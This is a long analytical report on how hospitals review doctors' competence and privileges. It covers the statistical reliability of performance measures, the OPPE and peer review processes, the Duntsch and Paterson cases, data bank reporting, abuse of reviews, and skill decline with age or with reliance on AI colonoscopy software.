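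A simple analysis that adjusted only for age and sex attributed 13% of the variation in office visits to the doctors. After full adjustment for the patients' health and circumstances, and for reliability, the figure was 4% for office visits and 1% for hospital admissions. The typical doctor's score had a reliability of no more than about 0.40 on any measure, and for admissions it was 0.17. A doctor would have needed about 100 diabetic patients for a reliability of 0.80, which Hofer and colleagues describe as the usual minimum for decisions about individuals. None of the HMO's more than 250 primary care doctors had more than 85.

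Hofer and colleagues also looked at the HMO doctors with the worst blood-sugar results in 1991. Their scores moved back toward the average in 1992 even with no change in their patients, because bad luck had contributed to their ranking and did not fully recur. A hospital that had put those doctors under focused review in the meantime might have credited the review with the improvement.

Deaths after surgery are more serious than high blood sugar but much rarer. England's National Health Service began publishing individual surgeons' death rates in June 2013. Within weeks, Kate Walker and colleagues had calculated how many surgeons operated often enough for poor performance to show up in the figures. They required only a 60% chance of detecting a surgeon who was truly performing poorly. According to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely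 to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013), about three-quarters of surgeons doing heart operations or hip fracture repairs had enough cases over three years. Only 17% of those doing bowel cancer surgery did, and only 9% of those removing the esophagus or stomach. With five years of data, these last two figures rose to only about a third.

In *Individual surgeon mortality rates* (2016), Harrison, Drake and colleagues repeated the exercise with the published figures for six kinds of operation. The median colon cancer surgeon had reported 55 operations over three years, and 3% of patients nationally died within 90 days. If 100 surgeons with that caseload had a true death rate of 9%, three times the national figure, only about 20 would stand out from chance variation. A 90% chance of detecting that rate would require over 200 cases per surgeon. In thyroid surgery, where about one patient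 in 1,250 dies, a surgeon could work a whole career without doing enough operations to reveal a death rate five times the average. Across all six operations, every surgeon but one had an acceptable rating in the official figures. Harrison and colleagues conclude that a rate within the expected range is not reliable evidence of acceptable performance.

More detailed data on a wider set of outcomes may not solve the problem. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance*, a review, reports that Quinn and colleagues analyzed 30 months of data from a surgical quality registry, covering 2,724 physicians at 51 Illinois hospitals. The median reliability across seven outcomes was 0.1.

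Both British teams recommend counting outcomes that happen more often, and judging rare ones for the hospital or surgical team as a whole. This would give the public more reliable figures but be of limited use to a credentials committee deciding about one surgeon.

### Measures of what the doctor decided

Numbers are much more reliable for some decisions that doctors largely control. Song and colleagues used insurance claims to study 8,788 specialists in five US metropolitan areas. They measured decisions in 14 situations where guidelines distinguish better from worse care, and the measures were generally reliable. Among patients with stable heart disease, the fifth of cardiologists who ordered the fewest stress tests ordered about 5 to 7 per 100 patients per year, depending on the area, while the fifth who ordered the most ordered 22 to 37.

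Gastroenterologists differed even more in how often they found polyps during screening colonoscopies. The top fifth found them in 77% to 84% of patients and the bottom fifth in 31% to 46%. These figures suggest that true rates average roughly 60%, with a standard deviation of roughly 15 percentage points. With those values, the formula gives a reliability of 0.70 after 25 colonoscopies. The surgeons in the earlier example needed 277 operations because their complications were rare and their true rates were close together.

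These results call for caution because some of the researchers worked for Embold Health, a company that rates doctors from this kind of data, and the analysis left out doctors with fewer than ten relevant patients. Process measures are also narrow. Hofer and colleagues cite earlier research in which the doctor accounted for up to 24% of the variation in how well patients on the heart drug digoxin were managed, but whether a doctor followed one guideline barely predicted whether they followed the others. A hospital could therefore know reliably that a gastroenterologist finds polyps and still know little about the rest of that doctor's work.

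### Asking colleagues and patients

Multisource feedback collects ratings from people who see different sides of a doctor's work. *Evaluation of physicians' professional performance* (Overeem, Wollersheim and colleagues, 2012) tested three questionnaires on 146 doctors at 26 Dutch hospitals. Fellow doctors answered 33 questions on matters such as diagnosis, technical skill and accepting feedback. Nurses and other co-workers answered 22, and patients 18. A reliability of 0.70 required ratings from five fellow doctors, five co-workers and 11 patients for each doctor. The three groups' ratings correlated with one another, but none correlated with the doctors' ratings of themselves.

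These numbers are manageable and far smaller than the caseloads needed for death rates. But the doctors in the study volunteered, and each nominated the colleagues who would rate them. The average rating from fellow doctors was 8.4 out of 9. Colleagues who like a doctor may all overrate them by a similar amount, which would make the ratings reliable but too high.

The Mayo doctors received similarly high marks, with neurologists averaging 4.94 out of 5 from their peers. Leep Hunderfund and colleagues cite minimums of 8 to 12 raters for surveys of colleagues and trainees and 30 to 50 for surveys of patients, which are higher than the Dutch minimums. Mayo's patient surveys met this standard, averaging 36 raters per doctor each year, but its other surveys averaged seven or fewer.

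When doctors' average ratings are all close to the maximum, counting only the share of top marks can separate them. Leep Hunderfund and colleagues calculated how many doctors would face a focused review if the hospital set its threshold one standard deviation below the mean. In the psychiatrists' colleague survey, 17% would face review based on average ratings and 31% based on the share of top marks. The second method spreads the doctors out but discards information, and the surveys had only about six raters per psychiatrist. With any threshold set relative to the department's average, some doctors will usually fall below it, however good the department is.

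### When two reviewers read the same chart

Hospitals usually have a colleague read a doctor's charts before withdrawing a privilege, rather than acting on a number alone. This review can correct for much of the effect of bad luck, but only if different reviewers would usually reach the same verdict.

Researchers often measure agreement between reviewers with kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 physicians rated 319 cases, and their overall kappa was 0.28. Some pairs reached 0.62, while others agreed slightly less often than expected by chance. The researchers found no link between physicians' ratings and their years in practice or earlier experience of peer review, so choosing more senior reviewers might not improve agreement.

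Later work has found similar problems among doctors who review other doctors' reports on whether patients are fit to work. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* tested a manual for these reviewers. Even with the manual, reliability on the main criterion was 0.39. Discussion between reviewers is only a partial remedy, because two people who discuss a case tend to agree more with each other but not much more with what a different pair would decide.

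Narrower questions seem to help reviewers agree. *Proposal of a Standardized Questionnaire to Structure Clinical Peer Reviews of Mortality* describes a form for reviewing deaths after pancreatic surgery. When reviewers reassessed 20 cases online, their majority verdict agreed well with the original review on whether the cause was surgical (kappa 0.89) and whether care could have been better (0.77), but less well on which surgical complication had started the decline (0.49). These results are encouraging, but 20 cases is a small sample, and a majority vote hides disagreement among reviewers.

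The imaginary surgeon lost the robotic privilege because a proctor and a committee found the same specific fault, which is better evidence than a general verdict of poor care. But the committee had the proctor's reports when it read the charts, and two reviewers without those reports might have reached a different conclusion.

### Looking for persistent outliers

If chance explains so much of a single year's score, a hospital can look for doctors who do badly year after year. Nguyen, Gilstrap and colleagues (2021) tried this with physician groups in *Using Consistently Low Performance to Identify Low-Quality Physician Groups*. They took insurance data on patients with diabetes or cardiovascular disease, ranked the groups each year on ten measures, and looked for groups that stayed in the bottom quarter. If each year's ranking were pure chance, 0.4% of groups would be in the bottom quarter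 four years in a row. For most measures, between 4% and 11% of the 353 groups with complete data were.

Combining different measures was much less useful. Fewer than 0.2% of groups were in the bottom quarter on all six diabetes measures in any year, and at most 1% were on all four cardiovascular measures. Poor performance persisted but was usually limited to particular parts of the work. A hospital that acts only when a doctor does poorly on every measure will probably identify nobody, and averaging all the indicators into a single score may hide a serious weakness in one of them.

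The study covered groups with at least 40 patients for each disease, so it cannot show that the method would work for individual doctors, who have fewer. A persistently low rank does not prove poor care either. Many patients stay with the same practice from year to year, so a practice whose patients have diabetes that is unusually hard to control could rank low every time if the risk adjustment didn't account for it.

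Pooling years of data is also slow. At 50 operations a year, the surgeons in the worked example would need five and a half years to reach 277 cases, longer than even a three-year renewal term. Charts that update after every case may detect a sudden change sooner. For routine data, Leep Hunderfund and colleagues recommend using several indicators together to prompt a closer investigation, such as an FPPE, to determine whether the concern is real. A hospital can then tolerate some false alarms, as long as it treats them as a reason to watch the surgeon operate and not as findings against the surgeon.

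## Do the reviews find unsafe doctors, and do hospitals act?

A hospital can find an unsafe doctor through routine review only if it carries out the review, and many hospitals do this badly. In 2025 the Joint Commission conducted 2,076 hospital accreditation inspections, which it calls surveys, and recorded 65,540 failures to meet its requirements, about 32 per survey. Vargas counts 1,638 failures under the medical staff standards, across 973 surveys. The most common was not following the hospital's own bylaws and policies, often because a patient's record lacked a complete history and physical examination. The second, third and fourth most common all concerned ongoing review (OPPE), as in 2024.

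*MS.08.01.03* (2023) gives the OPPE standard under its old number. The standard has separate requirements for the process, the data and the use of the results, and surveyors found hospitals that failed each one. Some had no defined process, or had one on paper but no reviews in the files, especially for telemedicine doctors and clinicians who rarely worked there. Others tracked the same few things for everybody, such as late records, length of stay and readmissions, and had no measure of quality specific to anesthesia, psychiatry or radiology. Hospitals sometimes used a department chief's opinion or a checklist instead of data. Some had figures only for a whole group, and some renewed privileges with no OPPE data at all.

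The number of citations doesn't measure how often patients are harmed, since a doctor with an empty file may be safe. Vargas ranks the requirements without saying how many citations each received, and more than half of the surveys found no fault under the medical staff standards. Still, the cited failures limit what a hospital could notice. A hospital that tracks an anesthesiologist's readmission rate but nothing about the anesthesia could renew a careless anesthesiologist's privileges for decades without seeing any sign of a problem in its data.

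The scope of privileges ranked fifth. Surveyors found clinicians performing procedures that their privileges did not cover. Vargas recommends random audits that compare what clinicians have done with what their privileges allow. Without this comparison, a hospital may not know whether clinicians are staying within their privileges.

ACHC's *Surveyor Newsletter 2025* (2025), from a smaller hospital accreditor, reports similar problems and gives OPPE a citation frequency of 26%. Its surveyors found missing indicators, indicators unrelated to the clinician's specialty, and results that never reached the credentials committee. Hospitals were having trouble with OPPE more than a decade earlier. In HPR's *OPPE standards catch some facilities out* (2013), Carol Mooney of the Joint Commission said that hospitals struggled most with defining the process, including who reviews the data, how often,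 and what results would lead to a doctor losing a privilege. Her colleague Ron Wyatt said that hospitals that did it properly would be able to "see outliers" in the data and coach those doctors.

### Zero clinicians out of 12,854

*The Joint Commission's Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation Process* (Donnelly, Podberesky and colleagues, 2024) examined how often OPPE data led six hospital systems to restrict a clinician's privileges. The systems reviewed 12,854 clinicians in the 2022 cycle. None of them lost a privilege, had one limited or failed to get one renewed after OPPE data alone had identified them as an outlier. The paper also estimated the labor cost of OPPE from the hours and wages of the data analysts, medical staff offices, department leaders and assistants who worked on it.

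The study's subtitle calls OPPE "Costly, Ineffective, and Potentially Harmful to Safety Culture", and the evidence for these three claims is uneven. Labor for the reviews came to $50.20 per clinician per year, or about $645,000 for all six systems. Donnelly and colleagues extrapolate this to $78.54 million a year nationally. The national total is large for a process that finds no unsafe doctors, but $50 is little to spend on checking a surgeon. Meldi and Ford estimated that processing a single reappointment cost $600 to $800.

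The evidence on effectiveness is stronger. Finding no cases in one year limits how high the true rate is likely to be, though it may not be zero. If OPPE alone led to action against one clinician in 4,300 each year, a group of 12,854 would have about a 5% chance of producing no cases, and a higher rate would make that even less likely. The national cost estimate implies about 1.56 million privileged clinicians, so that rate would mean roughly 365 actions a year, at about $215,000 each. These figures hold only if the six systems are typical, which is doubtful because most of the researchers worked at children's hospitals or university medical centers.

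The study also defined success narrowly. It did not count surgeons who were flagged by both a complaint and a poor scorecard, or those who improved after seeing their scorecard. It did not measure whether doctors take more care because they know they are being tracked. But the result is consistent with the low reliability of most outcome measures, which would rarely justify withdrawing a privilege on their own.

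The claim that reviews cause harm comes from radiology. Many departments had a second radiologist reread a sample of scans and score any errors in the first report. Hospitals could then use each radiologist's error rate as an OPPE measure. Donnelly and colleagues reviewed about 15 years of literature and concluded that radiologists saw this as punitive. If a score may affect a colleague's privileges, it is easiest for the reviewer to overlook the error, and then the department can't learn from it. The argument is plausible, but it applies to only one way of gathering data in one specialty.

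A Joint Commission representative replied in the same journal in March 2024, according to *Review of Article*, a summary by a law firm that defends doctors. The representative called OPPE essential for early detection and stressed that hospitals may choose their own measures. The Joint Commission's guidance similarly says that a "well-designed process" supports early detection of problems and a response to them. The surveyors' findings partly support this argument, because many hospitals lack such a process. But if large, well-staffed systems reviewed nearly 13,000 people and no action resulted, better design may not be enough. According to the law firm's summary, these systems learned of performance problems in other ways, such as complaints and incident reports.

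### Christopher Duntsch in Dallas

In the best-known recent American case, colleagues and hospital leaders had plenty of evidence that a surgeon was unsafe. Christopher Duntsch, a neurosurgeon, moved to Dallas in late 2010 after a residency in Memphis. Loyola University Chicago's *“Dr. Death” Loses Appeal, Court Upholds Life Sentence* reports that he had completed fewer than 100 operations in training, although the specialty's board expected residents to have experience with at least 240 spine cases. A hospital that confirmed only that he had finished his residency would not have learned this. He first received surgical privileges in the area in November 2011, at Baylor Regional Medical Center of Plano, according to Texas Observer's *Anatomy of a Tragedy*.

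In February 2012 Duntsch operated on Jerry Summers, his roommate and closest friend, who came out quadriplegic. Summers said Duntsch had spent the night before using cocaine, which Duntsch denied. The hospital kept Duntsch out of the operating room for about three weeks, then let him return for smaller procedures. In March he operated on Kellie Martin, a 55-year-old schoolteacher, in what should have been routine day surgery, and she bled to death in intensive care.

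Duntsch resigned the next month. James Girards, a lawyer and critic of the hospital, dates the hospital's parting letter to April 20, 2012. The Dallas Morning News' *Plano's Baylor hospital faces hard questions after claims against former neurosurgeon* quotes the letter as stating that there had been "no summary or administrative restrictions or suspensions" of his membership or privileges, and that all investigations were closed. Duntsch said he used the letter to get privileges at two Dallas hospitals.

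One of them, Dallas Medical Center, gave him temporary privileges that July. During a neck operation there, he cut an artery supplying Floella Brown's brain, and she later died. *Ippolito Robert MD Testimony*, a court transcript, reports that after the neck operation Duntsch wanted to open Brown's skull, although he had no privilege for that operation and the hospital had no equipment for it. Two administrators called Robert Ippolito, a senior surgeon, to intervene. The staff knew the limits of Duntsch's privileges and defended them, but those privileges had allowed him to perform the neck operation.

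He operated on Mary Efurd the next day and left her with permanent nerve damage. Robert Henderson, the surgeon who tried to repair the damage, found the work so bad that he suspected an impostor and sent a photograph of Duntsch to Memphis to check. Duntsch was not an impostor, and he went on to operate at other facilities until the Texas Medical Board suspended his license in June 2013, about 11 months after Efurd's operation.

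ProPublica's *Dr. Death* reports that Duntsch operated on 37 patients in roughly two years, and that 33 of them were injured during or after surgery. Two died in the hospital. A jury convicted him in 2017 of injuring Efurd, and an appeals court upheld his life sentence. Bad luck could not plausibly explain these results, but a routine scorecard might still have come too late, because Duntsch left the Plano hospital after five months, before a six- or twelve-month review cycle would have produced its first report. Proctors watching his first cases under a focused review (FPPE) could have seen the problem sooner.

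Barry Morguloff, another injured patient, sued the Plano hospital. *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2014) calls the affair "one of the most prolific mass torts" involving malpractice in Texas history. Morguloff and other patients alleged that the hospital had let Duntsch leave quietly without reporting him to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB). These were allegations, not court findings, but nobody disputes that after one of his patients was paralyzed and another died, Duntsch left with a letter describing a clean record.

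### Ian Paterson in Birmingham

Duntsch's career in Dallas lasted about two years. Ian Paterson, a breast surgeon in and around Birmingham, England, kept operating for eight years after colleagues first raised concerns. A National Health Service trust, a public body that runs hospitals, hired him in 1998 even though his previous hospital had temporarily suspended him in 1996. He also treated private patients at hospitals that had granted him "practising privileges", which are similar to the privileges an American surgeon needs.

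Paterson performed what he called cleavage-sparing mastectomies. A mastectomy for cancer is meant to remove all the breast tissue, but he left some behind for appearance, so the cancer could return. Colleagues at the trust questioned his operations in 2003. In 2007, after a new surgeon complained, the trust opened an investigation and told Paterson to stop the procedure. It let him continue other surgery until it excluded him in 2011. The lawyer Ian Kennedy, who reviewed the trust's response in 2013, criticized it for secrecy and for treating a danger to patients largely as a personnel matter.

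Paterson also operated on private patients who did not need surgery, after exaggerating or inventing their risk of cancer. In 2017 a jury convicted him of wounding ten of them, and he is serving a 20-year sentence. Outcome measures would have done little to reveal these operations, because healthy patients usually survive unnecessary surgery and his death and complication rates could have looked excellent. A reviewer would have had to compare the operations with the laboratory reports on the tissue and ask whether each patient had needed surgery.

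A government-commissioned inquiry led by Graham James reported in 2020 that both public and private hospitals had missed chances to stop Paterson. It recommended a single, public national record of where each senior doctor has practising privileges, which procedures they perform, and how often and how recently they perform them. The trust's partial restriction in 2007 shows why this would be useful. Paterson worked in several hospitals under different owners, and a limit on one operation protects patients only where the people running the operating room know about it.

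### Why hospitals wait, or let doctors leave

ProPublica points out that a neurosurgeon can bring a hospital millions of dollars in revenue, and gives this as the reason Duntsch could get privileges at one place after another. The department that would have to restrict a busy surgeon may also depend on the revenue that surgeon brings in. A hospital that has just recruited a surgeon has a further reason to hope that the first bad results were exceptions.

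Hospitals also face lawsuits whichever way they decide. Injured patients may sue a hospital that keeps a dangerous surgeon, a threat made more serious by cases such as *Darling* and *Johnson*, while a surgeon who is removed may sue over a lost livelihood. Texas law weakened the threat from patients, because its courts require anyone who sues a hospital for granting privileges to prove malice rather than carelessness, and the state caps damages for pain and suffering. A Texas hospital's lawyers could therefore have reasonably feared a surgeon's lawsuit more than a patient's.

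Physicians who review their colleagues have reasons to avoid criticizing them. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* (Sandborg, Hartman and colleagues, 2020) describes a former peer review process at a Stanford children's hospital in which committee members were reluctant to blame an error on someone from their own specialty, probably because they had to go on working together. When a case involved several specialties, each blamed the others. The people best qualified to judge a surgeon's technique often share a call schedule with the surgeon or depend on the surgeon for referrals.

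A quiet resignation suits almost everyone involved. The doctor keeps a clean record, the hospital avoids a hearing, and colleagues don't have to testify. Girards, a malpractice lawyer with a side in the dispute, describes letters like the one Duntsch received as a way to pass a problem doctor on to another hospital. The incentive is real, though, because a hospital that goes through with a hearing bears the full burden, while most of the benefit goes to patients at the hospital the doctor would have joined next.

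### What reaches the data bank

Congress created the NPDB to stop doctors from leaving their records behind when they moved. A hospital must report any action over competence or conduct that restricts a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days. It must also report a doctor who gives up privileges while under investigation or in return for not being investigated. A hospital that substantially fails to report can lose some of its legal immunity for three years.

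Under these rules, a hospital can avoid a report by suspending a doctor for 29 days, which is below the limit, or by letting the doctor take leave. A resignation may not be reportable either if the hospital has already closed its investigation or never formally opened one. The statement in Duntsch's letter that all investigations were closed was therefore relevant to whether the hospital had to report him to the data bank, as well as to what the next hospital would think. In Relias Media's *'Dr. Death' Case Holds Lessons for Risk Managers, Hospitals*, Michael Lyons, who represented one of Duntsch's patients, says at least two hospitals quietly ended the doctor's privileges without reporting him.

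Hospitals seem to report too few actions on privileges, though nobody can count the reports they should have filed and did not. The consumer group Public Citizen calculated in *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight* (2009) that about half of US hospitals had never reported one by the end of 2007, more than 17 years after the data bank opened. Before it opened, the federal government expected about 5,000 such reports a year, but the average was about 650. Some small hospitals may have had nothing to report, but that is much harder to believe of thousands of hospitals over 17 years. Still, the figures cannot show whether a hospital hid its actions or never took any.

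Even within one company, news of a problem may not lead to action. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why Dallas doctor accused of tampering with IV bags was allowed to practice while under investigation* covers the case of Raynaldo Ortiz, an anesthesiologist who gave up his privileges at one Dallas-area surgery center and kept working at another, both majority-owned by Baylor Scott & White. Prosecutors said he tampered with IV bags between May and August 2022, causing emergencies in several patients, and a jury later convicted him. Robert Oshel, a retired data bank official, told reporters the case was an example of too much secrecy about doctors' records. The public cannot look up a named doctor in the NPDB, so patients rely on hospitals to file reports and act on them.

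### Reviews as a weapon

The same procedures can harm a competent doctor. In the early 1970s, Timothy Patrick, a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, turned down a partnership in the town's main clinic and opened a competing practice. In the early 1980s, doctors from the clinic helped lead a review aimed at ending his privileges at the town's only hospital. He resigned before the review finished and sued the doctors under antitrust law. A jury found for Patrick, and in *Patrick v. Burget* (1988) the US Supreme Court let the verdict stand.

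Verdicts like this one frightened doctors who served on review committees. Congress responded with the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986, which also established the data bank. It protects reviewers and hospitals from paying damages if they reasonably believed they were improving care, made a reasonable effort to find the facts, gave the doctor notice and a fair hearing, and reasonably believed that the facts justified their action. Courts presume that a review met these conditions unless the doctor proves otherwise.

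Courts generally ask whether the reviewers' belief was reasonable, not whether they were sincere. A rival with bad motives may therefore be immune if the file contains enough to justify the decision, and most busy surgeons have a few poor outcomes that could serve as justification. The immunity does not cover civil rights claims or prevent a court from ordering a hospital to restore a privilege. Without it, however, fewer doctors would agree to judge a colleague, and hospitals would have one more reason to let a doctor like Duntsch resign.

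There are no reliable figures on how often hospitals abuse their reviews. In *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting*, Moore, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked 152 surgeons about their experience of FPPE and of systems that let hospital staff report doctors anonymously. Of those who answered each question, 62% said hospitals applied the process unequally, 71% reported delays in care or defensive medicine, and 57% avoided complex cases. Only 28% said they always learned when someone had reported them. The average effectiveness rating was 2.23 on a five-point scale.

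According to one surgeon's account in Moore and colleagues, the surgeon received two reports, one for taking too many X-ray images during an operation and one for taking too few with a different patient. Surgeons use these images to make sure they are operating on the right part of the spine. Nobody looked into whether either patient had been harmed. One respondent wrote that doctors who generate the most billing never get reported. Another claimed to have been fired after reporting a well-funded colleague whose inventions the hospital had a financial stake in. If true, this account combines both kinds of failure, because the hospital protected one doctor by removing another.

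The percentages deserve little weight because the sample was small and largely self-selected. One of the investigators sent the survey to surgeons in a personal email archive, and the team also posted it on LinkedIn, on a radiology website and in a WhatsApp group of 660 spine surgeons, most of whom practiced outside the United States. Recipients could forward it. More than half of the respondents were neurosurgeons, about four in five had been the subject of a report, and only 50 of the 152 answered the last question. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that surgeons with a grievance had more reason to take part.

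The survey also conflates focused reviews with anonymous incident reporting. The questionnaire's title referred to a "Patient Safety Reporting System", and many of the complaints concern anonymous reports by nurses rather than a proctor's evaluation of a surgeon's cases. A hospital can run focused reviews without acting on unverified anonymous reports. Moore and colleagues conclude that the two systems cause a net decline in safety, but they have no data on patients' outcomes. Their survey does show that some experienced surgeons distrust the process enough to say they turn patients away because of it. The patients most likely to be turned away are the sickest, who also worsen a surgeon's figures the most when risk adjustment is poor.

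### Keeping learning apart from judgment

At the Stanford children's hospital, Sandborg and colleagues tried to reduce this fear by separating the two purposes of peer review. Twelve specialty committees, which include nurses, examine cases in which something went wrong or nearly did. They look for faults in communication, teamwork and equipment as well as in medical decisions, and do not attribute errors to named clinicians. They also stopped using categories such as "error in judgment". About a fifth of the hospital's active clinicians take part.

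If a case raises doubts about one clinician's competence, the committee refers them to a separate group and keeps studying the wider problem. The clinician's supervisor and the medical staff's leaders decide whether to proceed. If they do, a panel that includes experts in the clinician's field meets at least three times, to examine the concerns, then hear the clinician, then decide what to do. A third process handles disruptive behavior, and its staff interview the people who complained to check that the concern is valid before taking it further. This check would address one of the complaints in Moore's survey, that hospitals act on unverified reports.

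From 2016 to 2019 the specialty committees reviewed an average of 207 cases a year and carried out 29 local improvement plans. The hospital also conducted two to four competence reviews and about seven behavior reviews a year. Sandborg and colleagues say that 99.5% of the activity concerned systems rather than individuals, but the share from these counts is about 95% (207 of roughly 217 reviews a year).

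Of 142 people invited to rate the new process, 104 responded, giving it an average of 4.2 out of 5 for being nonpunitive. But the survey went to committee members, who had helped run the process, not to the doctors it had judged. Sandborg and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show the process made patients safer. Their team included Lane Donnelly, who led the study of OPPE's costs, so the criticism and the proposed remedy come partly from the same person.

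The separation probably encourages people to discuss ordinary mistakes, which are much more common than dangerous doctors. It does less to address the reasons hospitals fail to act on dangerous doctors. A committee chair or another hospital leader must still decide to refer a colleague, and the colleague's supervisor helps decide whether the review goes ahead. State law still keeps all the deliberations confidential. The new committees would not prevent a hospital's leaders from keeping a dangerous but profitable surgeon, or from letting one resign with a clean reference letter.

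## How do clinical skills fade, and can the reviews catch it?

Christopher Duntsch injured patients from his first months in Dallas. A good surgeon who gets somewhat worse between 45 and 65 is harder to notice, and probably much more common. Skills can fade because a clinician rarely uses them, because medicine changes and the clinician doesn't keep up, because of illness or aging, or because a tool has taken over part of the work. Each cause calls for a different response. A course can update a doctor's knowledge of heart drugs, but it won't help a doctor with early dementia. Much of the research records only a doctor's age or years since graduation, which mixes these causes together.

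### Knowledge that goes out of date

Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, searched nearly 40 years of medical literature for studies that related doctors' performance to their age or time in practice. They found 59 articles with 62 sets of results. In 32 of these, older or more experienced doctors did worse on every outcome. In another 13, they did worse on some outcomes and no differently on the rest. Thirteen found no association, two found that performance rose and then fell, and two found some improvement with experience.

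The results were most consistent for knowledge, where all 12 studies found that longer-serving doctors knew less. In one of them, Ayanian and colleagues asked 1,211 doctors about treatments for heart attacks. Doctors under 40 were more likely to believe in drugs that trials had shown to save lives, and less likely to believe in drugs that trials had discredited, such as preventive lidocaine. Older doctors who still trusted lidocaine had probably learned that using it was sound practice.

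Knowledge also affects what doctors do. In 14 of the 19 studies of treatment, older or longer-serving doctors followed the accepted standards less closely on at least some measures. Beaulieu and colleagues found that doctors with more than two decades in practice were less likely than those in their first ten years to prescribe aspirin for stable angina (odds ratio 0.58). Age made no difference to their use of two other kinds of heart drug, however, and a general loss of ability would probably have affected all three.

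Only seven studies looked at what happened to patients. The one Choudhry and colleagues considered strongest covered 39,007 people admitted with heart attacks and treated by 4,546 doctors. Mortality rose by 0.5% for every year since the doctor had graduated, after adjustment for the patient's risk, the hospital, and the doctor's specialty and caseload. The standard error was 0.27%, so the result falls just short of statistical significance.

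Comparing older doctors with younger ones is a weak way to study decline because it does not follow anyone over time. The older doctors may have known less from the start, having trained when medical schools taught less about trials and statistics. The studies' measures differed too much to pool, so Choudhry and colleagues counted studies instead. Their review therefore shows how often researchers found a decline, not how large it was. They also treated age and years in practice as interchangeable, so the review cannot separate outdated knowledge from aging.

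A hospital can often detect a doctor's outdated knowledge if it happens to track a decision that depends on that knowledge. For example, pharmacy records would show which cardiologists rarely prescribe aspirin. But a doctor who follows one guideline may ignore others, and no hospital tracks whether its doctors follow every guideline.

### Too little practice

In 2017, Tsugawa and colleagues published a study in the *BMJ* of older patients in US hospitals. According to the review *Can a doctor be too old to practice medicine?*, they found that patients of older doctors had higher mortality than patients of younger doctors in the same hospital, except when the doctor treated a high volume of patients.

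The exception suggests that regular practice protects skill. If so, a hospital should worry less about a busy doctor of 68 than about one who covers a few shifts a month. But preserved skill could also explain the high volume, because doctors who notice that they are slowing down may cut their hours while those who still feel sharp keep working. In that case, giving more patients to a doctor whose skills are fading would be a serious mistake.

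Hospitals can at least check directly for disuse by requiring a minimum number of cases for renewal, provided they also look at when in the three-year term those cases took place.

### Relying on an AI assistant

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen while the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether doctors who had become used to this help did worse without it.

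Four Polish centers introduced the AI software at the end of 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before with 648 from AI-free days in the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed both sets, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies in their career. The share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before.

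It is much less clear that the software caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. Counting those done with AI, they performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have differed in ways the records don't show. The study had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which could have shown whether they were hurrying. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

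The results from the AI days are puzzling too. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, slightly fewer than before they ever used it, though the difference could be chance. Earlier trials had found that such software raises the rate by about eight percentage points. If the patients were similar and the doctors were looking as hard as before, the rate on AI days should have been well above 28%. Perhaps the extra workload or the change in patients lowered the rate on all days, or the doctors may have begun to leave the searching to the software. Budzyń and colleagues lean toward the second kind of explanation, that people who expect help become less focused and less motivated.

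Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of almost 28 years. If the software did cause the fall, a lapse of attention seems more likely than a loss of ability, and attention might recover quickly once the software is gone. Doctors could still miss adenomas in the meantime. By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's findings a "reassuring signal". The Polish result is a good reason to test doctors periodically without their software, but it doesn't establish that AI erodes skill.

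### Aging and illness

Mental ability declines with age on average, but much more in some people than in others. A surgical review quoted by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) reports that it falls by more than 20% between ages 40 and 75 in the general population, and that some older physicians are profoundly impaired while others keep their abilities. *Physicians and Cognitive Decline* cites an estimate that as many as 28% of licensed US physicians aged 70 and over have mild cognitive impairment or dementia. It gives no comparable figure for the number whose patients have been harmed.

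Studies of surgeons' results find a smaller effect than these figures might suggest. *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality*, a meta-analysis, found that patients of older surgeons had 1.14 times the mortality of patients of middle-aged surgeons (confidence interval 1.02 to 1.28), though results varied widely across the underlying studies. The difference in major complications was not statistically significant, and the comparison with young surgeons was inconclusive. Some surgeons whose skills fade presumably retire or move to easier operations before their results suffer, so these studies may underestimate how much results would worsen if every surgeon kept doing the same operations.

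KFF Health News' *When the Doctor Needs a Checkup* describes a 78-year-old cancer surgeon who had begun to hesitate during operations and needed assistants to prompt him about the next step. The chief of surgery refused to sign his renewal until he had an evaluation at Sinai Hospital in Baltimore, which has run a two-day assessment for aging surgeons since 2015. The evaluation found mild cognitive impairment. His hospital took him out of the operating room but let him keep seeing patients in the clinic.

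In that case, a department chief noticed the problem and used the renewal to act on it. The assistants' prompting may have delayed the discovery. A good team can correct a surgeon's lapses for years, and the infection and reoperation rates may look normal during that time.

### Why routine review misses slow decline

Routine review (OPPE) usually compares a clinician with colleagues over the latest six or twelve months. This comparison cannot reveal a decline that the whole department shares. At all four Polish centers, the adenoma detection rate fell on days without AI. A doctor whose own rate dropped by six percentage points along with everyone else's would have kept the same rank among colleagues.

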